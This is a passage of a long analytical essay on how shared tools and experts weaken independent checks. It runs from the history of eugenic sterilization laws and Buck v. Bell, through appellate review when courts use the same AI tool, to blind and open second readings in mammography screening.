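| People get no proper hearing | Iowa (1914), Indiana (1921), Oregon (1921) | They get a court hearing, a lawyer, a jury if they ask for one, and an appeal |
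| Sterilization is a cruel or unusual punishment | Iowa (1914), Nevada (1918) | The law has no element of punishment |

Under the model law, a full-time "State Eugenicist" would survey the population and bring cases to court. The court could order the sterilization of anyone likely to have "socially inadequate" children. The ten socially inadequate classes included blind and deaf people, orphans, the homeless, paupers and people with epilepsy, a condition Laughlin had himself. A healthy person could be sterilized if at least a quarter of their possible children would probably be inadequate, or if at least half would carry an inferior trait without showing it. Nobody in 1922 could calculate such fractions for poverty or homelessness, though Laughlin thought the science of heredity had become reliable enough.

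Under the model's procedure, people could try to show that they did not fit the definition, but they could not argue against the state sterilizing those who did.

### Carrie Buck's lawyers

Virginia adopted parts of the model in 1924. *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (Lombardo, 1985) reconstructs how this happened from private letters and hospital minutes. Albert Priddy, who ran the state's Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, had been sterilizing women since 1916 under a vague law about medical treatment. Among them were the wife and a daughter of George Mallory, a sawmill worker. Police had arrested them while he was away at work, and a commission had declared them feeble-minded.

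Mallory wrote to Priddy to demand the return of another daughter, telling him, "I am a humanbeen as well as you are." Priddy threatened to have him arrested. A court freed the daughter, but a jury rejected Mrs Mallory's claim for damages. The trial judge reportedly warned Priddy to stop sterilizing patients until the law changed, and the suit frightened the heads of the other state hospitals into stopping too.

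Priddy's first attempt to change the law won only one vote in committee. A few years later the state was short of money, and sterilizing patients so that it could discharge them looked like a way to save some. Aubrey Strode, a former state senator and a friend of Priddy's, drafted a new bill, which passed with just two votes against. Strode took key phrases from Laughlin's model law but left out the State Eugenicist and the jury. He also applied the law only to people in institutions, a limit that three state courts had found unconstitutional. Strode warned the Colony's board that this limit was the law's main weakness and advised it to win a test case before any sterilizations were performed.

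The board chose Carrie Buck, who was eighteen. Her foster parents had her committed after their nephew raped her and she became pregnant. Her mother was already in the Colony. At the trial in November 1924, Laughlin supplied written testimony that Buck's defects were hereditary. He had never met her, and he got his description of her family from Priddy by mail.

Lombardo concluded that Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, intended to fail. Whitehead called no witnesses, though he could have produced school records in which a teacher described Buck's conduct and lessons as "very good". He had grown up on the farm next to Strode's. As a member of the Colony's board, he had regularly moved to approve Priddy's sterilizations. The Colony had recently opened a building named after him, and it paid him to defend Buck. After Virginia's highest court upheld the law in 1925, Whitehead and Strode told the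 board that the case was in "admirable shape" to go to the US Supreme Court.

The Supreme Court ruled against Buck by eight votes to one on 2 May 1927. Holmes (1927) wrote for the majority in *Buck v. Bell* that the procedure had protected her carefully. He said the justices could not reject the grounds for sterilizing her, since the legislature had declared that such cases existed and the lower court had found that hers was one. He argued that a state that could ask its best citizens to die for it could ask for smaller sacrifices from people who sapped its strength, and that the power to compel vaccination was broad enough to cover sterilization. He ended this main argument with "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." He then dismissed the complaint that the law applied only to people in institutions as "the usual last resort of constitutional arguments".

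Brandeis joined the majority. The only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a Catholic, who gave no reasons, so later judges had no dissenting argument to build on. Priddy had died in 1925, and his successor, John Bell, sterilized Buck that October. Her daughter, the third of the "three generations", later made her school's honor roll and died of an infection at the age of eight.

### Thirty states and Germany

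Twenty states passed sterilization laws in the ten years after the ruling, most of them modelled closely on Virginia's. By Lombardo's count, at least 32 states had such a law at some time. Estimates of the number of people sterilized range from about 60,000 to almost 70,000. About 20,000 of them were in California, according to Teaching American History, and more than 8,300 were in Virginia.

The Nazi government also drew on Laughlin's model for the sterilization law it passed in July 1933, within six months of taking power. That law too provided for special courts and appeals. The usual estimate is that the Nazis sterilized about 400,000 people, which is closer to Wellerstein's "many hundreds of thousands" than to Lombardo's claim of millions. Heidelberg University gave Laughlin an honorary degree in 1936.

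### Why the safeguards failed

Those who made these decisions had learned about heredity from the same people. Eugenics had supporters as different as Theodore Roosevelt, the civil rights leader W. E. B. Du Bois and the president of Stanford University. The Colony's four experts at Buck's trial provided little more independent evidence than one would have. Laughlin and a second eugenicist both worked for the Carnegie Institution. The other two were Priddy, who was the defendant, and the head of another hospital, who had also sterilized patients.

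Other experts opposed sterilization. Virginia's own welfare board published a condemnation of it in September 1926, the month Buck's lawyer, Whitehead, filed his brief with the Supreme Court. He did not mention such doubts until he had lost and asked for a rehearing. The appeal courts worked mainly from the trial record, so they could correct mistakes of law but had little chance of finding evidence that Whitehead had left out.

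Corruption in Buck's case does not seem to explain why so many states passed sterilization laws. Three friends rigged her lawsuit, but fifteen legislatures had passed such laws before anyone had heard of her, and twenty did so afterwards without any collusion that we know of. Lombardo argues that an honest defence might have overturned Virginia's law. It would very probably have helped Buck, because so many of the claims about her were false. But Holmes was willing to defer to a legislature's view of heredity, so better evidence might more easily have persuaded him that Virginia had chosen the wrong woman than that it should not sterilize anyone.

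The early court victories were also narrower than they looked. Most of the judges had objected to who the law covered or how officials applied it, and a better draft could meet those objections. Laughlin in effect credited the test cases with showing him what to change. Procedural mistakes varied from state to state, and the courts caught them, much as testing may have caught the unusual faults in Knight and Leveson's programs. But most of the judges, like most of the legislators, accepted that a state could decide who was fit to have children. Pennypacker rejected that premise, so redrafting would not have satisfied him.

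In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court removed the strongest ground on which lower courts could object to sterilization laws. Before then, judges had struck down most of the laws under the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees due process and equal protection. Afterward they had to rely on their own state's constitution or find a flaw in the procedure. North Carolina's highest court struck down that state's law in 1933 because it gave people no notice or hearing. The legislature passed a new law with a hearing the same year, and the state continued sterilizing people until 1977.

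### Who refused, and what they relied on

Sixteen of the 48 states never passed a sterilization law. They included Illinois, although a Chicago court had published Laughlin's book, and Pennsylvania, where governors vetoed bills in 1905 and 1921. Holmes had feared that the country would be "swamped with incompetence" without sterilization. People could check that prediction in states without these laws, and it did not come true in Illinois, Pennsylvania or Massachusetts.

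States with and without sterilization laws differed less in practice than a map of the laws would suggest. Laughlin recorded 42 sterilizations in New York institutions while that state's law was in force, all of them by private arrangement with patients and their families. His book also describes cases in Massachusetts and Illinois, which had no sterilization law. Comparison between states was also slow to correct the error. In 1936 a committee of the American Neurological Association found little scientific support for compulsory sterilization, but states continued the practice for another forty years.

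The Supreme Court partly corrected itself in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942). Oklahoma had passed a law to sterilize people convicted three times of serious crimes, but it exempted embezzlers. The Court ruled unanimously for Jack Skinner, who had stolen chickens once and committed armed robbery twice. Justice William Douglas wrote that a clerk who embezzled money and a stranger who stole the same amount had done much the same thing, and that nobody had shown that only the thief's tendencies were hereditary. This was close to the equal-protection argument that Holmes had called a last resort. Harlan Stone, who had voted against Buck, was the only justice left from the 1927 Court, and he voted for Skinner.

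Douglas called having children "one of the basic civil rights of man", but he distinguished Buck's case instead of overruling it, and hospitals continued to sterilize patients. Virginia stopped in 1972 and repealed its 1924 law two years later. When former patients sued in 1980, a federal judge declined to reconsider whether the law had been constitutional, because the Supreme Court had upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, which the Court has never overruled.

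Many early objectors had reasons unrelated to the science of the day. Pennypacker appealed to the trust that parents had placed in the state. Nebraska's governor vetoed a bill in 1913, calling it more pagan than Christian, though the legislature passed another two years later. Historians usually trace Butler's dissent to his Catholic faith, and George Mallory objected because he had lost his family. An AI model trained on the respectable medical and legal writing of 1922 would probably have produced advice that the experts favoured sterilization and that Laughlin's draft met the courts' objections. If every governor had followed that advice, there might have been no state like Pennsylvania to compare with Virginia.

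## Appellate review when both courts use the same AI tool

Carrie Buck's two appeals did not expose the weak evidence against her, because her own lawyer probably wanted her to lose. An appeal corrects a mistake only if the losing party seriously contests the ruling and the higher court can see what the lower court missed. The higher court is less likely to see it if judges in both courts take advice from the same AI tool.

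### Why the loser starts the appeal

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, asked why a society would pay for a second court instead of spending the money on better trials. He answered that litigants have information about mistakes that courts lack. A tenant who paid the rent in cash knows that the judge was wrong to believe the landlord's denial. If people who lost wrongly appeal more often than people who lost rightly, the higher court hears only a fraction of all cases but most of the mistaken ones. This is also why the right to start an appeal belongs to the losing litigant rather than the higher court.

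Suppose a builder has lost a claim for $100,000 and an appeal costs $30,000. The higher court reverses 60 per cent of wrong rulings and, by mistake, 10 per cent of right ones. If the ruling was wrong, an appeal is worth $60,000 on average, so the builder appeals. If the ruling was right, an appeal is worth only $10,000, so the builder gives up. The cost of appealing therefore deters appeals against right rulings before they reach the higher court.

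Real litigants' decisions to appeal depend on more than whether the trial court was wrong. Many prisoners appeal whatever the odds because they have little to lose, and some people with good cases can't afford to appeal. The law scholar Edward Schwartz also objected that Shavell's appeal judges look only at what happened at trial and infer nothing from the decision to appeal. If only wronged people appealed, a judge who noticed this could reverse every ruling, and then every loser would start to appeal. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, did not think the objection damaged his argument. Real judges also have to justify a reversal from the record.

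Appeals can prevent errors as well as correct them. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argued that a judge who expects a higher court to reverse a bad ruling will try not to make one. If the threat works, few appeals take place, so it costs little.

Suppose that the mistake in the builder's case came from an AI model that the appeal judges also consult, and that they reverse only 10 per cent of such mistakes. An appeal is then worth $10,000, the same as if the ruling had been right, so the builder gives up. The appeal court never sees the case, and the trial judge never learns of the mistake. The builder's lawyer may advise giving up even sooner after asking the same model whether the ruling contains an error.

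### How closely the higher court looks

An appeal court normally works from the written record of the trial and doesn't hear the witnesses again. A rule called the *standard of review* sets how much the appeal court must defer to the lower court. American courts use three main standards.

| Standard | Typical question | What the appeal court asks |
|---|---|---|
| De novo ("afresh") | What does this statute mean? | What is the right answer? |
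| Clear error | Did the driver run the red light? | Is the trial judge's finding plainly mistaken? |
| Abuse of discretion | Should the trial wait for a sick witness? | Was the decision outside the range open to a reasonable judge? |

Appeal judges defer to trial judges on facts, because trial judges watched the witnesses, and on matters of discretion, because the law allows several acceptable decisions. They don't defer on the meaning of statutes, which they can read as well as anyone. Usually three judges hear an American appeal, so two of them must accept a mistake for it to prevail, and the third can publish a dissent that later courts may adopt.

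An error from a shared model can pass all three standards of appellate review. On a question of law, the appeal judges owe the trial judge no deference, but if they ask the same model, they will probably get the same answer and may believe that they reached it independently. On a question of fact, they look for an obvious mistake, and a model's mistakes seldom look obvious. On a matter of discretion, they ask whether the decision was reasonable, and a model can nearly always supply reasons for it.

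### What the shared tool does to the error rate

Suppose that trial courts get 15 per cent of cases wrong and that an independent reviewer catches 60 per cent of those errors. After appeal, 6 per cent of cases are still wrong. (For simplicity, every loser appeals and the reviewer never reverses a right ruling.)

Now suppose that half of the errors, 7.5 cases in a hundred, come from a tool that the reviewer also uses. The reviewer still catches 60 per cent of the other errors, leaving 3 cases wrong, but catches only 10 per cent of the tool's errors, leaving 6.75 wrong. After appeal, 9.75 per cent of cases are wrong, more than one and a half times the earlier rate, although the trial courts make no more errors than before.

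But courts would presumably buy the tool because it reduces errors. If half of all trial errors still came from the tool, 65 per cent of all errors would survive the appeal, so the tool would have to cut trial errors from 15 per cent to about 9.2 per cent to leave litigants no worse off. The tool might also help the reviewer by reading a record of thousands of pages that no judge has time to finish. The last row of the table assumes that the tool cuts trial errors to 10 per cent, that it causes half of those, and that it helps the reviewer catch 90 per cent of the other half.

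| Share of all cases | Wrong at trial | Wrong after appeal | Wrong after appeal because of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 15% | 6% | 0% |
| Shared tool | 15% | 9.75% | 6.75% |
| Shared tool, and nobody appeals its errors | 15% | 10.5% | 7.5% |
| Shared tool that improves both courts | 10% | 5% | 4.5% |

In the last row, fewer people end up with a wrong ruling than if the courts had no tool. But both courts made nine in ten of the remaining errors, and courts in neighbouring states with the same tool would make them too. Nobody has measured these rates in real courts. The result depends most on the share of the tool's errors that the reviewer catches, which could be far higher than 10 per cent if the errors are easy to spot.

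### Why a supreme court waits for disagreement

Appeal courts also check one another. The US federal appeal courts cover 12 regions called circuits and have the last word in more than 99 per cent of federal appeals, according to Taboni (2025), in *The Path of Law*. A ruling binds only the courts in its own circuit, so two circuits can give opposite answers to the same question, which is called a circuit split. The Supreme Court often lets several circuits rule on a new question before it takes a case, a process called *percolation*. By the time it does, judges on each side have had to answer the other's arguments, and people in different regions have lived under different rules.

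Taboni collected more than 1,300 decisions on questions that were new to the circuit deciding them, and found that the circuits split on 35 per cent of the issues. A split makes the Supreme Court more likely to take a case. Earlier research that Taboni cites found that the number of circuits on each side correlates with the side the Supreme Court takes. If the justices treat the count as evidence, its value depends on how independently the circuits decided.

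Circuits already learn from each other. Former law clerks told Taboni that on a new question they looked to what other courts had written, though their judges didn't always follow it. In Taboni's model, two courts rule in turn. Each has imperfect private information about the right answer, and the later court sees the earlier ruling but not the information behind it. A ruling against the earlier court's own leanings is especially informative. If a conservative court reaches a liberal result, a more liberal court has good reason to agree. In the data, splits after such rulings were rarer the further apart the two courts were ideologically.

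The model assumes that, given the facts of the case, the two courts' private information is independent. That assumption fails if clerks in both circuits start by asking the same AI. Suppose that five circuits are each right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If they decided independently and all agreed, the odds that they were right would be about 69 to 1. If all five adopted the answer of an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, the odds would be only 19 to 1, even though the AI is more accurate than any one of the courts. When the AI was wrong, the circuits would not split, and the Supreme Court would have less reason to review the question.

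### The tools that judges have

In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues sent the survey that Ho and Martin cited to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). More than 60 per cent of the 112 who responded had used an AI tool in their work, but only 22.4 per cent used one weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use. About two judges (1.8 per cent) said that they used AI to "make decisions", and about five (4.5 per cent) to "inform decisions" (Thomsen, *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, 2026).

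The survey can't show whether trial and appeal judges rely on the same tools, because only six of the 51 appeal judges in the sample replied. Judges with strong views about AI may have been more or less willing to answer than others, and judges don't always know what their staff use. The survey is also a year old, which is a long time for this technology.

Learned Hand, a start-up that sells an AI tool built for courts, announced a contract with the Michigan Supreme Court in August 2025, after a pilot in which users compared the tool's work on past cases with the court's own (Learned Hand, 2025). CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* describes trials in two of California's largest trial courts. In Los Angeles, six judges and their research attorneys use the tool under a contract worth about $314,000, mainly for research, summaries of motions and help with draft rulings.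 In Riverside, seven attorneys are testing it under a $10,000 agreement. The tool combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had not published any results when CalMatters reported.

The same AI tool serves Michigan's highest court and trial courts in California. Appeals from Los Angeles don't go to Michigan, so no case has yet passed through the tool twice under these contracts.

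The Los Angeles contract would allow that to happen inside a single court, however. It permits the court to use the tool on motions to exclude evidence from criminal trials and on motions by convicted people who want the court to reconsider their cases. The tool could help one judge admit evidence and, years later, help another decide whether the conviction should stand. The court says it won't extend the tool beyond civil cases until its leaders are comfortable, and that it is months or years away from putting such a tool into full use. Its AI policy requires disclosure only when AI wrote an entire document, so a prisoner might never learn the tool had played a part.

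England and Wales are closer to having the same AI tool at every level of court, since every judge there has Microsoft's Copilot. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance covers all judges under the Lady Chief Justice and the Senior President of Tribunals, including those in the tribunals and the Court of Appeal. A tribunal judge and the appeal judges who review the ruling therefore have the same assistant. How often they use it on the same case is unknown.

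Ballard's *A Code of Artificial Conduct* describes a similar New York policy from October 2025, which restricts every judge and employee of the state's court system to approved AI products, including Copilot Chat. Courts have good reason to keep such lists short, because judges must not put confidential drafts into a public chatbot. But a short list also makes it likely that the trial judge and the appellate judge use the same product.

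### A dog in a hot car

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the D.C. Court of Appeals voted two to one to reverse an animal cruelty conviction, and judges on both sides consulted ChatGPT. Niya Ross had left her dog in a parked car in Washington for about an hour and twenty minutes, with the windows open a few inches, on a September afternoon in 2023 when the temperature reached 98°F. Firefighters freed the dog. The trial judge said that nobody needed an expert to see that Ross had failed to protect the dog from the weather.

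The appeal judges decided for themselves whether the evidence was sufficient, but they had to view it in the light most favourable to the guilty verdict. The majority still found a gap in the evidence, because nobody had shown how hot the car was inside and the animal control officer had testified that Cinnamon didn't seem to be in distress.

Judge Joshua Deahl, who dissented, thought common sense filled the gap. He asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a car in those conditions was harmful, and the answer began with "Yes". His three law clerks asked the same question and got the same conclusion in slightly different wording. Deahl then described to ChatGPT an older case in which the court had reversed a conviction for leaving a German shepherd outside in the cold for five hours. This time ChatGPT answered, in effect, that it depended. Deahl wrote that both answers matched his own common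 sense.

The majority replied in a footnote by asking ChatGPT about the value of a car from an earlier case. The court had held in that case that a jury could not infer, without more evidence, that a working ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT estimated its value at $3,000 to $5,000, which the majority took to show that ChatGPT can be confident about a fact that the law does not regard as proved. Deahl then asked ChatGPT whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt", and it said that this depended on the car's condition and mileage.

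The case shows that judges who share a tool can still reach different results. The judges disagreed about how far common sense can replace evidence in a criminal trial, and neither side left that question to ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's answer about the dog matched the trial judge's conclusion. If all three appeal judges had treated it as decisive, Ross's conviction would have stood, as many people will think it should have. By repeating the question, the clerks tested whether the answer was consistent, as Representative Roe did with ten attempts on Grok, but they did not add three more opinions.

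Judge John Howard, who voted with the majority, wrote separately that the opinions contained his court's first published discussion of AI in decision-making. He praised both colleagues for using the tool to think about the case without delegating the decision to it. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026) summarises a paper he has since co-written, which proposes a way to identify the parts of a court's work where using high-performing models would not violate due process. The judges in Ross's case also printed their questions, so readers could see how far ChatGPT's answer depended on the wording. When judges ask privately, a later court has no record to examine.

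### Who noticed the invented quotations

In the summer of 2025, two federal trial judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued rulings containing serious AI-generated errors. The rulings misquoted state law, named people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Wingate's ruling had paused a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools. His law clerk had used Perplexity, and an intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT. Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reported that neither ruling had gone through the usual review in chambers.

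Litigants noticed the errors, and the judges withdrew the rulings, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Shavell's mechanism thus worked before an appeal was needed, because the parties had a motive to read every line and knew what they had and hadn't said.

Higher courts have caught similar mistakes. In April 2026 Quebec's Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award because references central to its reasoning did not exist, according to BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026). A California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations the parties supplied, and a federal appeal court vacated a result after a lawyer's AI tool attributed invented quotations to real cases. Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* describes both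 rulings.

Anyone with access to a law library can discover that a case doesn't exist. Success in catching fake citations is therefore little evidence that courts would catch an error of judgment in a ruling that cites real cases accurately but gives too little weight to one side. The losing party might sense that something was wrong with such a ruling, but would have no fake citation to point to.

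### Less deference for rulings that AI helped to write

In *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, says that appeal courts may need to examine AI-assisted rulings more closely. He reasons that a trial judge can explain a decision, whereas an AI system often can't show how it weighed the evidence, and the appeal court can't examine the system's training data for bias. He therefore sees a strong case for de novo review of every part of a ruling that AI influenced, including findings of fact, decisions about evidence and awards of damages.

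His best argument is that an appeal court has no reason to defer to a trial judge's findings if they came from an AI summary of the testimony, because the judge's advantage of having watched the witnesses did not shape them. The argument is weaker if the judge listened, decided and then used AI to tidy the prose. AI's opacity is also less distinctive than it sounds, because nobody can inspect a human judge's mind either. Appeal courts have therefore always reviewed the stated reasons and compared them with the record. Mixon, who manages attorneys at a California appeal court, replies in *The invisible co-judge* (2025) that those stated reasons may no longer be the real ones if a judge relies on an answer that the judge can't explain.

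Schlegel concedes that wider review would mean more work for appeal courts and might slow cases down. It would also give trial judges a reason to keep quiet about using AI, and it would do little to correct errors from a shared tool. In the worked example, suppose that fuller review raised the share of ordinary errors the reviewer caught from 60 per cent to 80, while the reviewer still used the trial court's tool and caught 10 per cent of the tool's errors. The share of cases left wrong would fall from 9.75 per cent to 8.25. If the reviewer instead worked without the tool and caught 60 per cent of all errors, it would fall to 6 per cent. For this reason, some proposals would bar reviewers from using the trial court's tool.

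### Rulings that no appeal would reverse

A shared tool can also change what courts do without producing any ruling that an appeal court would call wrong. Karin Schwartz, a California judge, calls this "discretion flattening" in *The art of judging in the era of AI* (2026). She describes a case in which the law lists several factors that reasonable judges could weigh differently. An AI tool summarises the factors accurately and recommends a sensible result. The analysis is so orderly that the judge may not notice that other results were open, or may notice and still settle near the recommendation.

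Schwartz acknowledges that a lawyer's brief or a clerk's memo can have the same effect, but she replies that people tend to trust machines more. She cites experiments from 2019 in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. In later experiments at the Wharton School, access to AI improved people's answers when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and their confidence rose even after bad advice. These experiments did not test judges deciding cases.

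Suppose the law allows a sentence of two to six years for some offence, and judges have been giving sentences across that range. They adopt a tool that usually suggests four, and within a few years nearly everyone gets about four. Defendants with similar records now receive similar sentences, which is fairer. But if four years is too harsh, appeals won't correct it, because each sentence is within the permitted range. There will also be few people who served only two years, and so little evidence from their later lives that two was enough.

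The tool's suggestion could easily lean one way. Slaw's *Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a Canadian column about judges who write with AI, cites a study in which ChatGPT wrote more than 140,000 legal memos and systematically recommended prosecution, even when the evidence was minimal or the police had clearly violated the constitution. A reader of the column suggested checking whether judgments are converging by counting how many different authorities courts cite each year and measuring how similar the wording of comparable decisions has become, using the years before AI drafting as a baseline.

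### Quebec's limits and the case for the tools

Quebec restricts judges' use of AI more than most places do. The Court of Québec's *Judges’ Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* announces guidelines that the province's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts adopted together. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), judges may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to do some administrative work and to find information in specified sources. They may not use it for legal reasoning, weighing evidence or credibility, or drafting the reasons for a decision. The courts were already working on the rules when a newspaper reported in March 2026 that a judge's decision cited cases that did not exist.

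If judges at every level obey these rules, a model's mistake can't enter the trial judge's reasoning and then the appeal court's. But if both courts used a search tool that overlooked the same page of a long record, both would miss that page. The guidelines also bind judges but not lawyers, so both courts may read briefs that lawyers prepared with the same model. Quebec's judges had also been trying out more ambitious tools. The Superior Court of Québec (2026) reported on a pilot in which 22 volunteer judges tested nine AI assistants, built with Microsoft's software, for tasks such as translation, citation and research into legislation.

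American guidance leans more towards careful use. eDiscovery Today's *Judicious Judge’s Guide* (2026) introduces a handbook by four judges, including Schlegel, and a professor, which aims to help judges use AI in ways that strengthen their work. After writing and releasing a 130-page ruling in the ordinary way, Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge who co-wrote the handbook, had an AI tool draft the findings of fact from public court documents. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), he said that with such a draft, and time to check it, the parties could have had their answer in two months instead of ten.

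Eight months matter a great deal to someone waiting for compensation or for permission to see a child. Appeal courts are short of time too. Howard noted in *Ross* that his court has had nine judgeships for about 55 years, while the courts and agencies it reviews have each grown to more than 100 judges and other adjudicators. An overworked panel may miss errors that a tool would find. Shlomo Klapper, who founded Learned Hand, adds that people can test a machine for bias more readily than they can test a human judge. Researchers can put the same case to a model a thousand times, changing only the defendant's race, which they can't do with a judge. But they have to look for the right bias, and they probably won't look for one they share.

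Rodriguez could judge the AI draft well because he had already written his own ruling. A judge who starts from the draft saves most of the eight months by skipping that work, but then has no independent ruling to compare the draft with.

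## Second opinions and panels of reviewers

A judge who reads an AI draft before deciding is much like a doctor who reads a colleague's diagnosis before examining the patient. Medicine has the best evidence on how this affects the second person's judgment, because a biopsy or the course of the illness often shows who was right.

### How often a second opinion differs

*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) compared the diagnoses of 286 patients before and after primary care clinicians referred them to specialists at the Mayo Clinic. The specialists reached the same diagnosis in 12 per cent of cases, a more precise version of it in 66 per cent and a distinctly different one in 21 per cent.

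This doesn't mean that primary care gets one diagnosis in five wrong, because clinicians refer the patients who puzzle them and the specialists could order more tests. Diagnoses changed less often when patients sought a second opinion themselves. In the studies that *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* reviewed, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50 to 57 per cent of cases and changed it in 13 to 15 per cent.

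Two doctors can also agree on the diagnosis and differ over what to do. *Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* (Lipitz‐Snyderman, Chimonas and colleagues, 2023) examined 120 patients who went to a New York cancer centre for a second opinion. For 42 of them, the centre recommended a treatment that was expected to spare them some harm or lengthen their lives, and in 29 of those cases it had confirmed the original diagnosis. Of the 42 patients, 21 were advised to have less surgery or none, and six to have more. The doctors who assessed these changes worked at the same centre and estimated the outcomes without following the patients, so the study is better evidence that doctors differ than that the second doctor was right.

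### Blind and open review

A second review is *blind* if the reviewer gives a view before seeing the first reviewer's, and *open* if the reviewer sees the first view from the start. Most medical second opinions are open, since the consultant usually knows the first diagnosis.

In open review, the second reviewer sees the first one's reasons and can test them, and may find a flaw that a fresh look would miss. Open review also takes less time than blind review. Its main weakness is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one meets. Suppose a blind reviewer catches 60 per cent of a colleague's mistakes. An equally able open reviewer who accepts the colleague's judgment in a quarter of cases, and judges the rest afresh, catches only 45 per cent (0.75 × 0.6).

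The best measurements of what a second opinion adds come from breast screening. In many European programmes, two trained readers examine every mammogram, and the programme recalls a woman for more tests if the readers find something suspicious. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018), Coolen, Voogd and colleagues studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms that two radiologists had each read without knowing the other's assessment. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers found another 82, but also recalled 530 women who turned out not to have cancer.

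Even blind readers' misses were far from independent. A further check found six more cancers, and 162 appeared before the women's next screening, so the first readers had caught 616 of 866 cancers, or 71 per cent. If the second readers had been equally good and their misses unrelated, they would have caught about 178 of the remaining 250, but they caught fewer than half that number. A likely reason is that many early tumours don't show on a mammogram.

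Evidence is mixed on how much it helps to hide the first reviewer's judgment from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blind and open second reading using records of 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending for the first time, the second reader agreed 74.7 per cent of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8 per cent if they couldn't. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second reader recalled about 2.3 per cent of such women in either case. Anchoring therefore made second readers more likely to repeat an alarm, but not noticeably more likely to repeat a miss. Blind and open reading found about the same number of cancers.

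A Dutch programme that alternated between blind and open reading month by month got a different result. Blind reading caught 83 per cent of cancers and open reading 76 per cent, though blind reading also led to more false alarms. Different recall rules may explain part of the difference. The Dutch programme recalled a woman if either reader asked for it, whereas English centres sent disagreements to a third reader or a group.

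A second opinion can also depend on who gave the first. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) reports that second readers in north-east Scotland agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. This had no visible effect on the number of cancers found, but the study covered only 11 readers. An AI tool that outscores most of its users may influence them as a senior colleague would. The paper cites an experiment in which wrong AI suggestions swayed radiologists at every level of experience, and the least experienced most.

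### Software that marks the image for both readers

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, roughly a tenth of them all. The radiologists saw every score. On mammograms that scored 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists saw only after first examining the images without the marks.

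Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the trial's main results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The first row of the table comes from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| Outcome | Two radiologists | AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
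| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in the second row could be chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI support was not appreciably worse on that measure. Radiologists also did about 44 per cent less reading. AI support was the better procedure for the women in the trial.

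The procedure also made the readers less independent. About nine women in ten had one human reader instead of two, and that reader knew that the program had given a score below 10. For the remaining tenth, both radiologists saw the same score and marks, and the second also saw the first one's assessment, as was normal in that region. The trial compared whole procedures, so it can't show how much the marks made the two readers' judgments more alike. If the marks had often misled both readers, false alarms should have risen, but Lång and colleagues found a false positive rate of 1.5 per cent in each group.

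Cancers that the program scores too low are the greater concern. In earlier studies of the same version, 10 to 13 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening scored below 10. Under the trial's procedure, those women would have only one reader, who would see the reassuring score. If a whole country adopted the program, a type of tumour that it underrates would lose its second reader in every region at once. But the mistake would eventually be discovered, because the women would fall ill and cancer registries would count them.

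Software can also work as a separate reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the radiologists did not see the program's result, and a high enough score sent the mammogram to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. One radiologist plus the program found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. The UK has begun recruiting for a much larger trial, which will invite nearly 700,000 women (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026) and tests whether software can replace the second human reader (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). When a radiologist and a program work separately, they can still disagree, and each disagreement leads someone to look again.

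### Ten copies of one model

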